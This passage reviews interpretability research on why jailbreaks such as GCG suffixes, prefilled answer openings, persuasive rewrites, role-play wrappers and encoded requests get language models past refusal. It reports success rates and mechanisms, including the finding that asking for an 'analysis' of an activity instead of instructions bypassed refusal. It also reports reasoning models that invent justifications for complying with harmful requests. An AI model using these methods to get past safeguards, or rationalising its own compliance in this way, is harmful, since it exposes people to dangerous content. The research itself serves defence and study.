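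Suppressing a few heads is therefore enough to make these models comply, though Yin and colleagues do not claim that real attacks work only in this way. Their findings also help explain how a refusal head can stay at full strength in a jailbroken model. The method used by He and colleagues counts only what a head adds directly to the choice of the next word, so it gives little weight to early heads, whose effects pass through later layers. An attack could disable several early heads while the head in layer 21 still works as usual.

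Yin and colleagues pooled the attacks, so their results cannot show whether GCG and PAIR suppress the same heads. They did separate the effect of the request's words from the effect of the text the attack adds. The added text pushed the suppressed heads down by about 1.5 standard deviations and the strengthened heads up by about the same amount, while the request's words affected both groups similarly. This division is clear for a suffix but not for PAIR, which replaces the request with one whose harmful and persuasive words cannot be separated.

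### Suffixes that dominate the last tokens before the answer

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that blocking attention from the suffix to the template tokens stops GCG jailbreaks. They also tested the reverse. They took 300 pairs of prompts with the same harmful request, one jailbroken and one not, and copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one. Most of the failed prompts then produced a harmful answer, even though their text had not changed.

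To measure how much of the attention output at the last template token comes from the suffix, they defined a dominance score. Let $Y$ be the total attention output at that token in one layer, and $Y_T$ the part that comes from a set of tokens $T$. The dominance of $T$ is

$$D_T = \frac{Y_T \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}.$$

The dominance scores of all the tokens add up to 1. For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 3) and the request (0, 1), the total is (3, 4). The suffix then has a dominance of 21/25, or 0.84, and the request 0.16. Ben-Tov and colleagues say that the suffix hijacks the token when it supplies nearly all of the total.

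Averaged over the upper half of Gemma2-2B's layers, GCG's suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as any of the alternatives tested, which were random strings, irrelevant sentences, formatting instructions, orders to begin with a harmless phrase, and a hand-written jailbreak that orders the model to agree. In a successful example, the request's contribution began to vanish after the seventh layer. This pattern was common among GCG suffixes and rare among the alternatives, including the hand-written jailbreak.

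More dominant suffixes also jailbroke a larger share of requests, with a correlation of 0.55 in the most predictive layers across 350 GCG suffixes. The relationship held even among prompts the model had refused, which rules out one version of the outcome confound. Weakening the 1% of attention contributions with the highest attention scores cut the success of a set of GCG prompts from 60% to 9% on Gemma2-2B, 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most one point.

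A weaker version of the effect may extend beyond GCG. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) compared the last prompt token's attention to the harmful request with and without an attack. On Gemma2-9B, the median ratio of attention under attack to attention without it fell from about 0.8 at the start of a GCG search to about 0.3 at the end. Attention sums to 1, so any added text takes some away from the request. But the suffix was the same length at both points, so the further fall must come from the choice of tokens.

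Hu and colleagues found the same trend for AutoDAN and for many-shot jailbreaking, which puts many examples of compliance before the request. They replaced random parts of the surrounding text with a placeholder, and as the attack weakened, attention returned to the request. They call the phenomenon universal, but their attention analysis did not include PAIR.

The two studies measure different things and need not conflict. Many kinds of added text may draw attention away from a request, while only optimised suffixes take over the template tokens almost completely. Neither measure is easy to apply to a rewriting attack such as PAIR, because both compare the harmful request with the text around it, and a PAIR prompt no longer contains the original request. Researchers could instead measure attention to the words in a rewritten prompt that express the harmful aim, but they would have to decide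 which words those are.

Hijacking also fits poorly with the scores from He and colleagues. If a suffix crowds out the request at the template tokens, the refusal signal there should weaken, yet GCG left the refusal head's score at 0.99 or above in Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. The studies used different models, and the closest pair is Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, the refusal head's score fell to 0.85, about a third of the way to its level on harmless requests.

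### The first few words of the answer

A rival explanation places the common weakness in safety training, not in the prompts. Qi and colleagues call it shallow safety alignment: training changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer, so any attack that gets past those tokens meets little resistance afterwards. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

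$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.8. The harmful answer becomes 500 times less likely, but an attack that restores the first factor to 0.5 makes it as likely as it was before training.

Qi and colleagues tested this by comparing how a chat model and its base model predicted each next token of the same harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Further training on 100 harmful examples also changed predictions for the first few tokens most, and six updates raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. On this account, GCG works by making an affirmative opening likely, and supplying the opening directly works for the same reason.

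Newer open models still have the weakness, to very different degrees. *Sockpuppetting* reports that an attacker who could write the opening of the answer and try three versions of it succeeded on 22% of requests to Gemma-7B, 90% to Llama-3.1-8B and 99% to Qwen3-8B.

Qi and colleagues propose training the model to recover after it starts a harmful answer. They built 256 examples, each with a harmful request and a refusal. Half of the time the refusal came at once, and otherwise it abruptly followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also trained the model on ordinary requests with its original answers, which kept it from losing its other abilities. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training.

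| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, benchmark of 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, requests from GCG's own benchmark | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Many answers sampled under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Request hidden in code | 82.5% | 53.5% |
| Jailbreak prompts shared online | 4.0% | 0% |

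The training nearly eliminated attacks that supply the opening, but GCG still succeeded on almost one request in five. Qi and colleagues ran GCG afresh against the retrained model, so the suffixes could adapt to the new training, and reported the best three of ten runs. A model that recovers from 40 tokens of a harmful answer should also recover from an affirmative opening, so some suffixes seem to do more than produce one.

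Ben-Tov and colleagues used a different method and also concluded that the suffix keeps helping the jailbreak after the answer has begun affirmatively. They forced an affirmative opening and then blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens. For most suffixes, this still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks. A supplied opening was also more effective when combined with a GCG suffix than with a meaningless string.

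Safety training that affects more of the answer may make attacks harder. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its training method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard form of preference training did. The effect persisted between tokens 20 and 100 of the answer and made the models more robust to supplied openings.

### Whether the opening explains rewriting attacks

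Shallow alignment could still explain PAIR's success, even though PAIR sets no target opening. A rewritten request might make the usual refusal phrases unlikely at the start of the answer, and the model would then continue as its base model would. But this explanation covers any jailbreak that avoids an immediate refusal, whatever the cause. It identifies the opening as the weak point without explaining how the prompt prevented a refusal.

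The explanation can be tested. If the opening determines whether an answer is harmful, few answers should begin with a refusal and turn harmful later. Even the base model rarely gave a harmful answer after Qi and colleagues forced it to open with a refusal. He and colleagues did see some answers turn harmful after a refusal, but they do not report how common these were, so the exceptions could be rare.

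None of the additional attacks that Qi and colleagues tried settles the question for fluent rewrites. The jailbreak prompts shared online are readable, but they worked on only 4.0% of requests before the recovery training, so the training had little to prevent. A cipher attack failed both before and after. The third attack, which hides the request in code, is not designed to produce an affirmative opening, and it was the only one with a high success rate at the start. The training reduced that rate by about a third, compared with more than 90% for supplied openings. Shallow alignment may therefore account for part of the code attack's success, but most of that success remained after the training.

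Running PAIR against the retrained model would be a fairer test. A large drop in its success rate would suggest that rewriting attacks also depend on getting past the first few words. If the drop were small, the rewritten request might be affecting the whole answer, whereas the suffixes seem to affect only the opening. Or the answers might be milder, so that the model has less harmful text to react to once it has begun. Scoring the answers against the original request would help to separate these explanations, because a milder answer should satisfy less of the request.

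Information about harm seems to persist past the opening of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* inserted the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers, and found that the signal of harmfulness at those tokens was clearer the further the answer had gone. This signal reflects the answer so far as well as the prompt, so it might also appear when a rewritten request has led the model to write harmful text without an affirmative opening.

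## Whether the model is convinced that the request is harmless

A jailbroken model may answer because the prompt has convinced it that the request is harmless, or it may answer while still representing the request as harmful. Only the first would be persuasion in the ordinary sense. The model's activations at the last template token can look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a measure of how harmful the model represents the request to be that does not also measure refusal.

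### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the template

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a measure of whether a model judges a request harmful by looking slightly earlier in the prompt. They compared activations at the last token of the user's message and the last template token in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Both tokens can carry information about the whole request, but refusal depends partly on the template tokens in between. When the researchers left those tokens out, refusals of plain harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2.

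To find out what the tokens at the end of the request and the end of the template encode, the researchers used requests that the models had handled wrongly. Some were harmful requests that a model answered, and others were harmless requests that it refused, such as a question about how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy. In every layer, the researchers computed one average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered, then checked which average the mishandled requests resembled. At the end of the request, the mishandled requests mostly grouped by harm, so the harmful requests that the model answered were close to other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused.

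Zhao and colleagues turned this into two scores. Let $h^l_{\text{req}}$ be the activation in layer $l$ at the end of the request, $h^l_{\text{temp}}$ the activation at the end of the template, and each $\mu^l$ the average activation of a group of requests at the matching token. With $L$ layers,

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h^l_{\text{req}}, \mu^l_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h^l_{\text{req}}, \mu^l_{\text{harmless}})\right],$$

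$$\Delta_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h^l_{\text{temp}}, \mu^l_{\text{refused}}) - \cos(h^l_{\text{temp}}, \mu^l_{\text{accepted}})\right].$$

Suppose a request has cosines of 0.8 and 0.5 with the harmful and harmless averages in one layer, and 0.6 and 0.5 in another. The differences are 0.3 and 0.1, and the harm score over the two layers is their average, 0.2. A positive score means the request looks more like the harmful group. The scores measure only which group an activation resembles, although Zhao and colleagues call them the model's beliefs.

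On Llama 2, the two scores rose and fell together for requests that the model handled correctly. But harmless requests that it refused had clearly low harm scores, and many harmful requests that it answered had positive ones. These results are a reason for caution about the claim, made by He and colleagues among others, that jailbreaks mislead a model about whether a request is harmful, because the outcome confound could also make jailbreak requests resemble harmless ones.

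### A question that reverses the usual answers

Zhao and colleagues also computed a difference-of-means harmfulness direction from the harmful and harmless groups, at the end of the request, and a refusal direction from the refused and accepted groups, at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the average cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1. For comparison, the average cosine with the refusal direction was 0.57 for new requests that the model refused and −0.14 for those it accepted. Some of the difference between the two directions may arise only because the researchers computed them at different tokens.

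Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, with refusal rates in Llama 3 of up to 94% and 100% respectively. Because refusals alone cannot show that the directions do different things, the researchers designed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it call for opposite words. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request the correct answer is "No", which is also a typical word of refusal.

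Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Llama 3 showed a similar pattern, as did Qwen2 with other wordings of the question.

The result for the harmfulness direction is hard to explain as a side effect of refusal, because a push towards refusal should have produced more "No" answers, not fewer. The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence because, in both tests, the word this direction favours was also the correct answer, so a small change in the model's judgement could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also added the harmfulness direction only before the question, but had to add the refusal direction at every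 token of the prompt because it had almost no effect at the request's tokens alone. The experiment shows that the two directions have different effects, but the refusal direction may still sometimes affect judgement.

Even a strong harm signal does not always cause refusal. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than adding the refusal direction, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the harm signal may sometimes be insufficient by itself. There also seems to be more than one harm signal. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. Subtracting a harmfulness direction made the model call requests involving hate, harassment and violence harmless 100% of the time if the direction came from that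 category, but only 32% of the time if it came from political campaigning.

### The harm score under three kinds of attack

Suppose a suffix and a persuasive rewrite both get the same model to comply. The invented scores below show how the two prompts could score the same just before the answer but differently at the end of the request.

| Prompt (invented numbers) | Harm score | Refusal score | Result |
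|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.30 | 0.30 | Refuses |
| Same request with a suffix | 0.25 | −0.20 | Complies |
| Persuasive rewrite | −0.10 | −0.20 | Complies |
| Harmless request | −0.30 | −0.30 | Complies |

The harm score shows that the model still represents the prompt with the suffix as harmful but represents the rewritten prompt as harmless. The refusal score alone would suggest that the two jailbreaks work the same way.

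Zhao and colleagues measured the harm score on jailbreak prompts that had succeeded against each model. They used the score as a detector, called Latent Guard, which flags any prompt scoring above zero. The suffixes came from GCG, the persuasive prompts followed the method of Zeng and colleagues, and the templates came from GPTFuzz. The table also includes plain requests that the models handled wrongly.

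| Prompts tested | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful GCG suffixes, share read as harmful | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Successful templates, share read as harmful | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Successful persuasive prompts, share read as harmful | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Plain harmful requests that the model answered, share read as harmful | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Harmless requests that the model refused, share read as harmless | 100% | 78.5% | 91.6% |

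Suffixes almost never make a harmful request look harmless by this measure. Persuasive prompts do so in 58.4% of successful attacks on Llama 2, 35.0% on Llama 3 and 25.0% on Qwen2. The two kinds of prompt therefore differ at the end of the request in all three models, although both lead to compliance. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that an optimised suffix works by convincing the model that the request is harmless.

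Persuasive prompts do not all work the same way. On Llama 3 and Qwen2, most of the successful ones still scored as harmful. They could have worked by weakening refusal, as a suffix does, or by flattery. The harm score cannot distinguish between these explanations because it detects only persuasion that a request is harmless.

The results for templates are mixed. Templates leave the harm score high in both Llama models, but in Qwen2 the guard missed almost half of them. This difference may come from the prompts as well as the models, because each model's test included only the templates that had worked on it.

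Among the plain harmful requests that the models answered, the guard classified only 59.3% as harmful for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2, both lower than for persuasive prompts on the same models. These were mostly requests on subjects where models often fail to refuse, so some are cases in which the model never recognises the harm. A harmless reading under a persuasive prompt could have the same cause, if the model would have misjudged the original request anyway.

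The cutoff at zero can miss smaller changes. If a suffix lowered a request's score from 0.30 to 0.02, the request would still count as harmful, even though its score had fallen most of the way to the cutoff. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero may not be the right boundary. However, the averages in their comparison of jailbreaks are consistent with the detection rates. For some attacks, the average harm score stayed high while the average refusal score turned negative.

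A model can also learn to comply without being convinced that a request is harmless. The researchers fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harm score of those requests barely changed. Kabir and Tiganj, by contrast, found that their fine-tuned models mostly stopped rating harmful requests as policy violations when asked. The results may differ because the studies used different methods and models, but a model's stated judgement may also disagree with its activations at the end of a request.

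### A convinced model or a milder request

A persuasive rewrite could lower the harm score by convincing the model that the request is harmless, or by asking for something less harmful. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the original request asks for a strategy to break into a government database and steal information. The rewrite proposes a hypothetical exercise, emphasises prevention and describes the discussion as purely educational. A careful human reader might also judge this version milder, in which case a lower harm score would be accurate.

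Zhao and colleagues identified refusals by phrase matching, so if rewriting made a request harmless, a harmless answer, such as an essay on how to protect databases, would still have counted as acceptance. This is less of a problem for suffixes, because they leave the request unchanged.

Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe, is a useful comparison because it doesn't answer requests and so has no refusal to overcome. It flagged none of the successful persuasive prompts for Llama 2, 6.8% for Llama 3 and 17.8% for Qwen2, but at least 97.8% of the suffix prompts for every model. So Llama Guard, like the target models, rates most persuasive prompts as harmless. Either these prompts really are milder, or their framing misleads both models. In both cases, the target model's harm score seems to reflect something in the text that is not specific to the model's own decision.

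Llama Guard, an outside classifier, did much worse than the harm score on these prompts, so the target models had kept some information that it missed. That counts against the simplest version of the softening explanation, in which nothing harmful is left to detect.

The score may also depend on how closely a prompt resembles the examples that define harm. Most of the harmful examples were short, direct requests from AdvBench, the collection that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. Adding a suffix leaves such a request intact, but a persuasive paragraph looks quite different. The Qwen2 version of the guard caught only 21.5% of the sexual content in a collection that OpenAI uses to test content moderation. Adding a small number of sexual examples to the harmful group, 50 in the researchers' illustration, raised this to 94.1%. A low score can therefore result from unfamiliar text. Templates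 are also unlike short requests, but the guard caught all of them in both Llama models, so unfamiliar text alone does not always lower the score.

The harm score may also give extra weight to the words nearest the token where the researchers read the activation. In the printed template, the harmful request comes last, right where they take this reading. In the persuasive example, the last sentence is a reassurance about education.

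A cleaner test would keep the request fixed and change only the reason for granting it, as Meincke and colleagues did with their matched controls. If the harm score fell when an expert's endorsement replaced a novice's, milder wording could not explain the drop. They used commercial models, whose activations outside researchers cannot read, but their design would work on an open model.

### Role play around an unchanged request

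Role play allows a similar comparison, because the harmful request can stay visible while the setting around it changes. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four role-play wrappers that placed a request in an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study. They tested these on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. For each harmful request, they also wrote a benign counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. Depending on the model and the set of requests, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain harmful requests. Under role play, they refused between 0% and 10.4%, averaged over the four wrappers.

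The matched pairs let the researchers measure how strongly a model's activations distinguish harmful from benign. Let $r$ be the average activation for the harmful requests minus the average for their benign counterparts, without a wrapper, and let $\delta$ be the same difference with one. The share of the original contrast that remains is

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

As an example with invented numbers, if $r$ is (3, 4) and a wrapper changes the contrast to (3, 3), then $\rho$ is 21/25, or 0.84. If the wrapper changes the contrast to (1, 0.5), $\rho$ is 0.2. Chowdhury and colleagues computed $\rho$ separately over the request's own tokens and over the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. The table shows their results, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers, for AdvBench requests that the model refused without a wrapper.

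| Model | At the request, role play worked | At the request, model still refused | Where the answer begins, role play worked | Where the answer begins, model still refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | No such cases | 0.07 | No such cases |

The contrast at the request was about as strong when role play worked as when it failed. The two cases differed only where the answer begins, and the contrast there was weak even when the model still refused. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that role play weakens a safety relay, meaning a link through which information about harm reaches the decision to refuse. On this account, the model does not need to be convinced that a request is harmless, because it still represents the harm but that representation has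 less influence on the answer.

Results were similar on a larger model and with automatically written prompts. On Llama-3.1-70B, the security exercise raised harmful compliance from 2.5% to 34.2%. When it worked, $\rho$ was 0.74 at the request and 0.07 at the start of the answer. With role-play prompts that a language model generated, $\rho$ ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 at the request and from 0.05 to 0.09 at the start of the answer.

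The architecture guarantees part of this pattern. A language model processes text from left to right, so the parts of each wrapper that follow the request, including the task, the rules and the instructions about the answer, cannot change the activations at the request. The persona and the start of the scenario come before the request and could have changed those activations, so the high values at the request are more informative here than they would be for a suffix.

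A preserved contrast also leaves open whether the model still judges the harmful request to be harmful. For example, on an invented scale of harm, a harmful request might score 8 and its benign counterpart 2. If a wrapper lowers both scores by 3, to 5 and −1, the contrast is still 6, but the harmful request has moved halfway towards where the benign one started. Zhao and colleagues' score would reflect such a shift, since it compares each prompt with fixed groups. Their low detection rate for templates on Qwen2 is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

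The wrapper may also make the benign requests look worse. In one version of the security exercise, without the persona, the judge rated 31.4% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to benign requests as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues could not tell whether the answers had become harmful, discussed defence in ambiguous terms or confused the judge. If wrapped benign requests do invite harmful answers, the contrast before the answer would shrink partly because the benign prompts had changed.

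### Restoring refusal under role play

The researchers tested whether the weakened contrast matters by adding back the missing part, $r - \delta$, multiplied by a chosen strength. They added it at the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn, while the model processed a wrapped harmful request. On AdvBench, the best settings restored refusal to 100% for every wrapper on Llama-3.1-8B, to between 92.3% and 100% on Gemma, and to between 71.1% and 100% on Qwen2.5. These are the most favourable results, because the researchers computed the change and chose the settings on the same requests. On Qwen3, the change restored refusal almost completely for the security exercise and the historical case study but hardly at all for the military briefing.

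As with the refusal direction, a model that refuses again has not necessarily recognised the harm. In a related experiment on separate requests, Chowdhury and colleagues moved activations back towards their average value without the fictional scenario. This reduced harmful compliance, but it also raised refusals of benign requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma, so it did not restore the models' ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones.

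A narrower intervention did better. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the output of three attention heads in a single layer with their output from the prompt without the scenario reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points and raised refusals of benign requests by only 0.4 points. However, the model had given useful answers to just 14.3% of these benign requests before the change, so there were few useful answers to lose.

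The wrappers also do not seem to work mainly by offering a reason. Chowdhury and colleagues divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario, and a closing part with the task, rules and output instructions, and tested every combination on three models. Harmful compliance was 13.9% with no wrapper, 17.7% with the persona alone, 19.3% with the scenario alone, 26.4% with the closing part alone, and 80.2% with all three. If their separate effects simply added up, compliance with all three would have been about 36%. Under the mixture account, in which independent pieces of context multiply the odds of compliance, it would have been about 41%, though averaging over different models and requests makes this estimate rough. The parts therefore depend on one another, and the closing part, which had the largest effect alone, mostly specifies what to write.

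A small exploratory test on 32 requests is consistent with this. When a line in the scenario asked Llama-3.1-8B to explain how to carry out an activity, the model refused every time. When the line asked for an analysis or assessment of the same activity, the model gave harmful answers 53% to 81% of the time, depending on the wording. The new line contained no argument that the activity was acceptable. A softened request can therefore still produce harmful content, which makes it even harder to treat a low harm score as evidence that the model was persuaded the request was harmless.

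### Reasons that a model writes for itself

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which can show whether they have noticed the harm. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-14B still gave harmful answers to 91.1% of the wrapped requests from AdvBench and 87.9% of those from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a study by Qin and colleagues in which models complied under role play even though they had acknowledged the safety risk in their written reasoning.

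In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied this kind of compliance without jailbreak prompts. They tested open models trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 plain harmful requests. Afterwards, they did so for 60% to 95%. For 20% to 60% of these harmful answers, the model's reasoning included a justification for helping that the user had not given, such as the possibility that the user was a security professional or was writing fiction.

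The models usually recognised harmful requests as harmful, and could still answer them. In more than 85% of the cases where a model wrote its own justification, its reasoning also identified the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly whether each request was safe, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

However, the justifications also changed the activations. Yong and Bach extracted one direction for compliance and another for perceived harm from a Qwen model, and used them to analyse s1.1-7B, a reasoning model built on it. In 102 hand-labelled examples, a justifying sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the perceived harm score by 2.9 on average. As a control, they had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained a justification. The rewritten sentences changed the compliance score by −0.2 and the perceived harm score by 0.1.

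This is the closest evidence so far to persuasion in the ordinary sense. The text gives a justification that lowers perceived harm, and the control keeps everything before the justification the same. When the researchers raised perceived harm again after the justification, refusals returned, and more so as they increased the strength. This is what we would expect if the model had judged the request to be harmless.

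The model may instead be rationalising. The compliance score of s1.1-7B was already strongly positive at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, whereas the original Qwen model's was strongly negative. Training on reasoning problems had made the model more inclined to comply, so it may write a justification because one is likely to precede a helpful answer. The measurement of perceived harm may also be misleading because it comes from the last token of the justifying sentence. A sentence about a student or a novelist may look harmless regardless of how harmful the model considers the original request.

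Yong and Bach also trained a version of s1.1-7B on data that included as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety. It refused more than 95% of harmful requests in their safety tests, though about 37% of its safe responses still contained a justification for helping. The training had lowered the model's compliance score, and the same kinds of justification no longer led to harmful answers. Whether the model complies therefore depends only partly on how much a justification lowers perceived harm, because the model's general inclination to comply determines how much effect that justification can have.

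## Jailbreaks that do not fit one mechanism

The best evidence for a shared mechanism is that subtracting one attack's jailbreak vector from a model's activations can stop other attacks. Kirch and colleagues ran a stricter test on a wider range of attacks than the subtraction studies used. They checked whether features that predict success for some attacks also predict it for a held-out attack, and in most models the features did not.

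### Predicting success on an unfamiliar attack

The researchers applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and included the unmodified requests, for a total of 10,800 prompts. The methods include GCG suffixes, personas, encoded text, required openings for the answer and invented example dialogues, but not PAIR. They sent the prompts to five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a judge model marked which answers were harmful.

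For each model, the researchers trained probes on the activation at the prompt's last token to predict whether the attack would succeed. Some were linear and others were small neural networks, which can also detect features that matter only in combination. The table compares the probes' accuracy on new prompts from attack methods in the training data with their accuracy on a method left out of training. Guessing would score about 50% on the familiar methods.

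| Model | Linear, familiar methods | Linear, held-out method | Neural network, familiar methods | Neural network, held-out method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 77% | 47% | 75% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 62% | 86% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 64% | 81% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 79% | 87% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81% | 41% | 81% | 51% |

Accuracy on held-out methods fell in every model, and the neural network did worse than the linear probe in three of the five. The poor transfer therefore isn't simply due to linear probes missing complicated features. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features of the prompt. The attack that worked best also differed between models. It was a required opening on Llama 3.2 and Qwen, a persona on Ministral and a request for an encyclopedia article on Gemma.

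The probes transferred best on Ministral, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning. But attacks on Ministral succeeded 35.9% of the time, compared with 4.8% to 12.4% for the other models, so the probes may have transferred better because there were many more successful attacks to train them on.

The low accuracies may also exaggerate how different the attacks are. Each held-out set seems to have contained all 300 prompts for its method, and on Llama 3.2 no method succeeded on more than 14% of requests. Always predicting failure would therefore have scored at least 86%, but the linear probe averaged 64%, so it must have predicted success far too often.

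A probe trained on one attack can mispredict the results of another even if the same feature separates successes from failures in both. Suppose the feature has a value of 2 for failed prompts and 4 for successful ones under attack A, so the probe learns to predict success above 3. Attack B adds text that raises all the values by 3, to 5 and 7. The probe now predicts success for every prompt from attack B, and if 14% of them succeed, its accuracy is 14%. Checking whether successful prompts have higher values than failed ones within each attack would distinguish a misplaced threshold from a feature that doesn't predict success on the new attack.

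### A common shift with separate features

Defenders of a shared mechanism can accept that each method also has features of its own. The change that attack $j$ causes in the activations would then be

$$v_j = a_j d + u_j,$$

where $d$ is a direction away from refusal that all attacks share, $a_j$ is how far attack $j$ moves the activations along it, and $u_j$ is everything else the attack changes. Steering against $d$ can stop any attack that depends on $a_j$, whatever its $u_j$ looks like. A probe trained on several attacks learns whatever separates their successes from their failures, including parts of their $u_j$, and these can mislead it on a new attack.

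This account fits Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's finding that jailbreak vectors clustered by type but still blocked one another's attacks. It is weaker than the original hypothesis and does not specify how much of an attack's success comes from $a_j$, which seems to vary between models. In MPT 7B, the jailbreak vectors still blocked other attacks after the researchers had removed the component related to refusal. Kirch and colleagues accept that universal features may exist that their probes cannot detect, so their claims about universal features cover only those simple enough for current probes to find.

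They also tested whether the features affect behaviour. For the linear probe, they added or subtracted its weights in the model's middle layer. For the neural network probe, they adjusted the activations step by step until the probe predicted success or failure. They tried this on 100 plain harmful requests, first with probes trained on activations averaged over all layers and then with probes trained only on the middle layer. The figures are average rates of harmful compliance over the five models.

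| Change to the activations | Probe trained on all layers | Probe trained on the middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| Towards success, neural network | 41.0% | 22.0% |
| Towards success, linear | 27.8% | 33.4% |
| None | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Towards failure, linear | 15.2% | 13.2% |
| Towards failure, neural network | 4.8% | 16.2% |

When the probes were trained on all layers, the neural network had the larger effect in both directions. It reduced compliance more than a round of safety fine-tuning on the same data (11.8%), although the strongest ordinary jailbreak for each model was still the best attack (49.4%). Kirch and colleagues take the neural network's larger effect as evidence that the features behind jailbreaks are non-linear. But the linear probe had the larger effect when the probes were trained on the middle layer. The comparison is also uneven, because the interventions in the first column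 had to leave the models' MMLU scores nearly unchanged, while those in the second column only had to produce coherent answers.

The interventions show that activations at the end of a prompt contain features that influence compliance. They do not show that the attacks use separate features, because the researchers trained each probe on all the methods together and tested it on requests with no jailbreak. Training a probe on one method and using it to stop another would directly test whether the attacks use separate features.

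### Requests whose harm may go unrecognised

Some attacks hide the request instead of surrounding it with reasons to comply. An attacker might encode the text, split it into pieces that look harmless separately, or write it in a rare language or format. These are all cases of what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalisation. If the model does not recognise the harm, there is no refusal to overcome. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps their two categories and adds a third for lack of robustness and a fourth for attacks that combine the others.

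Encoded requests were among the least successful attacks on all five models that Kirch and colleagues tested. Small models often cannot decode such requests, as Wei and colleagues saw with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the chance of a harmful answer has two factors:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{decodes}) \times P(\text{answers} \mid \text{decodes}).$$

A small model that decodes 10% of requests and answers 80% of those will give harmful answers 8% of the time. A larger model that decodes 90% and answers 40% of those will do so 36% of the time. If more safety training lowers the share of decoded requests it answers to 5%, the larger model's rate falls to 4.5%. The jailbreak then succeeds at similar rates on both models, but only the larger one has learned to refuse. A more capable model can thus be easier to jailbreak in this way unless its safety training covers the new kinds of input it can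 understand.

There is little direct evidence about whether models fail to recognise the harm in these requests or recognise it without refusing, as Ball and colleagues suggested. The encrypted requests that He and colleagues tested roughly halved the refusal head's score in Llama-2-7B, but the prompts also contained decryption instructions, which alone could have affected the score.

The timing of the measurement also matters, because a model may decode the request or put its pieces together only as it writes the answer, and the harm might not be represented at the template tokens. Researchers could measure Zhao and colleagues' harm score at the end of an encoded request and again after the model has written the request out in plain language. If the score rose only at the second point, that would suggest the model had not recognised the harm in the encoded request. If it was high at both,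 that would suggest the model had recognised the harm but this had not triggered a refusal.

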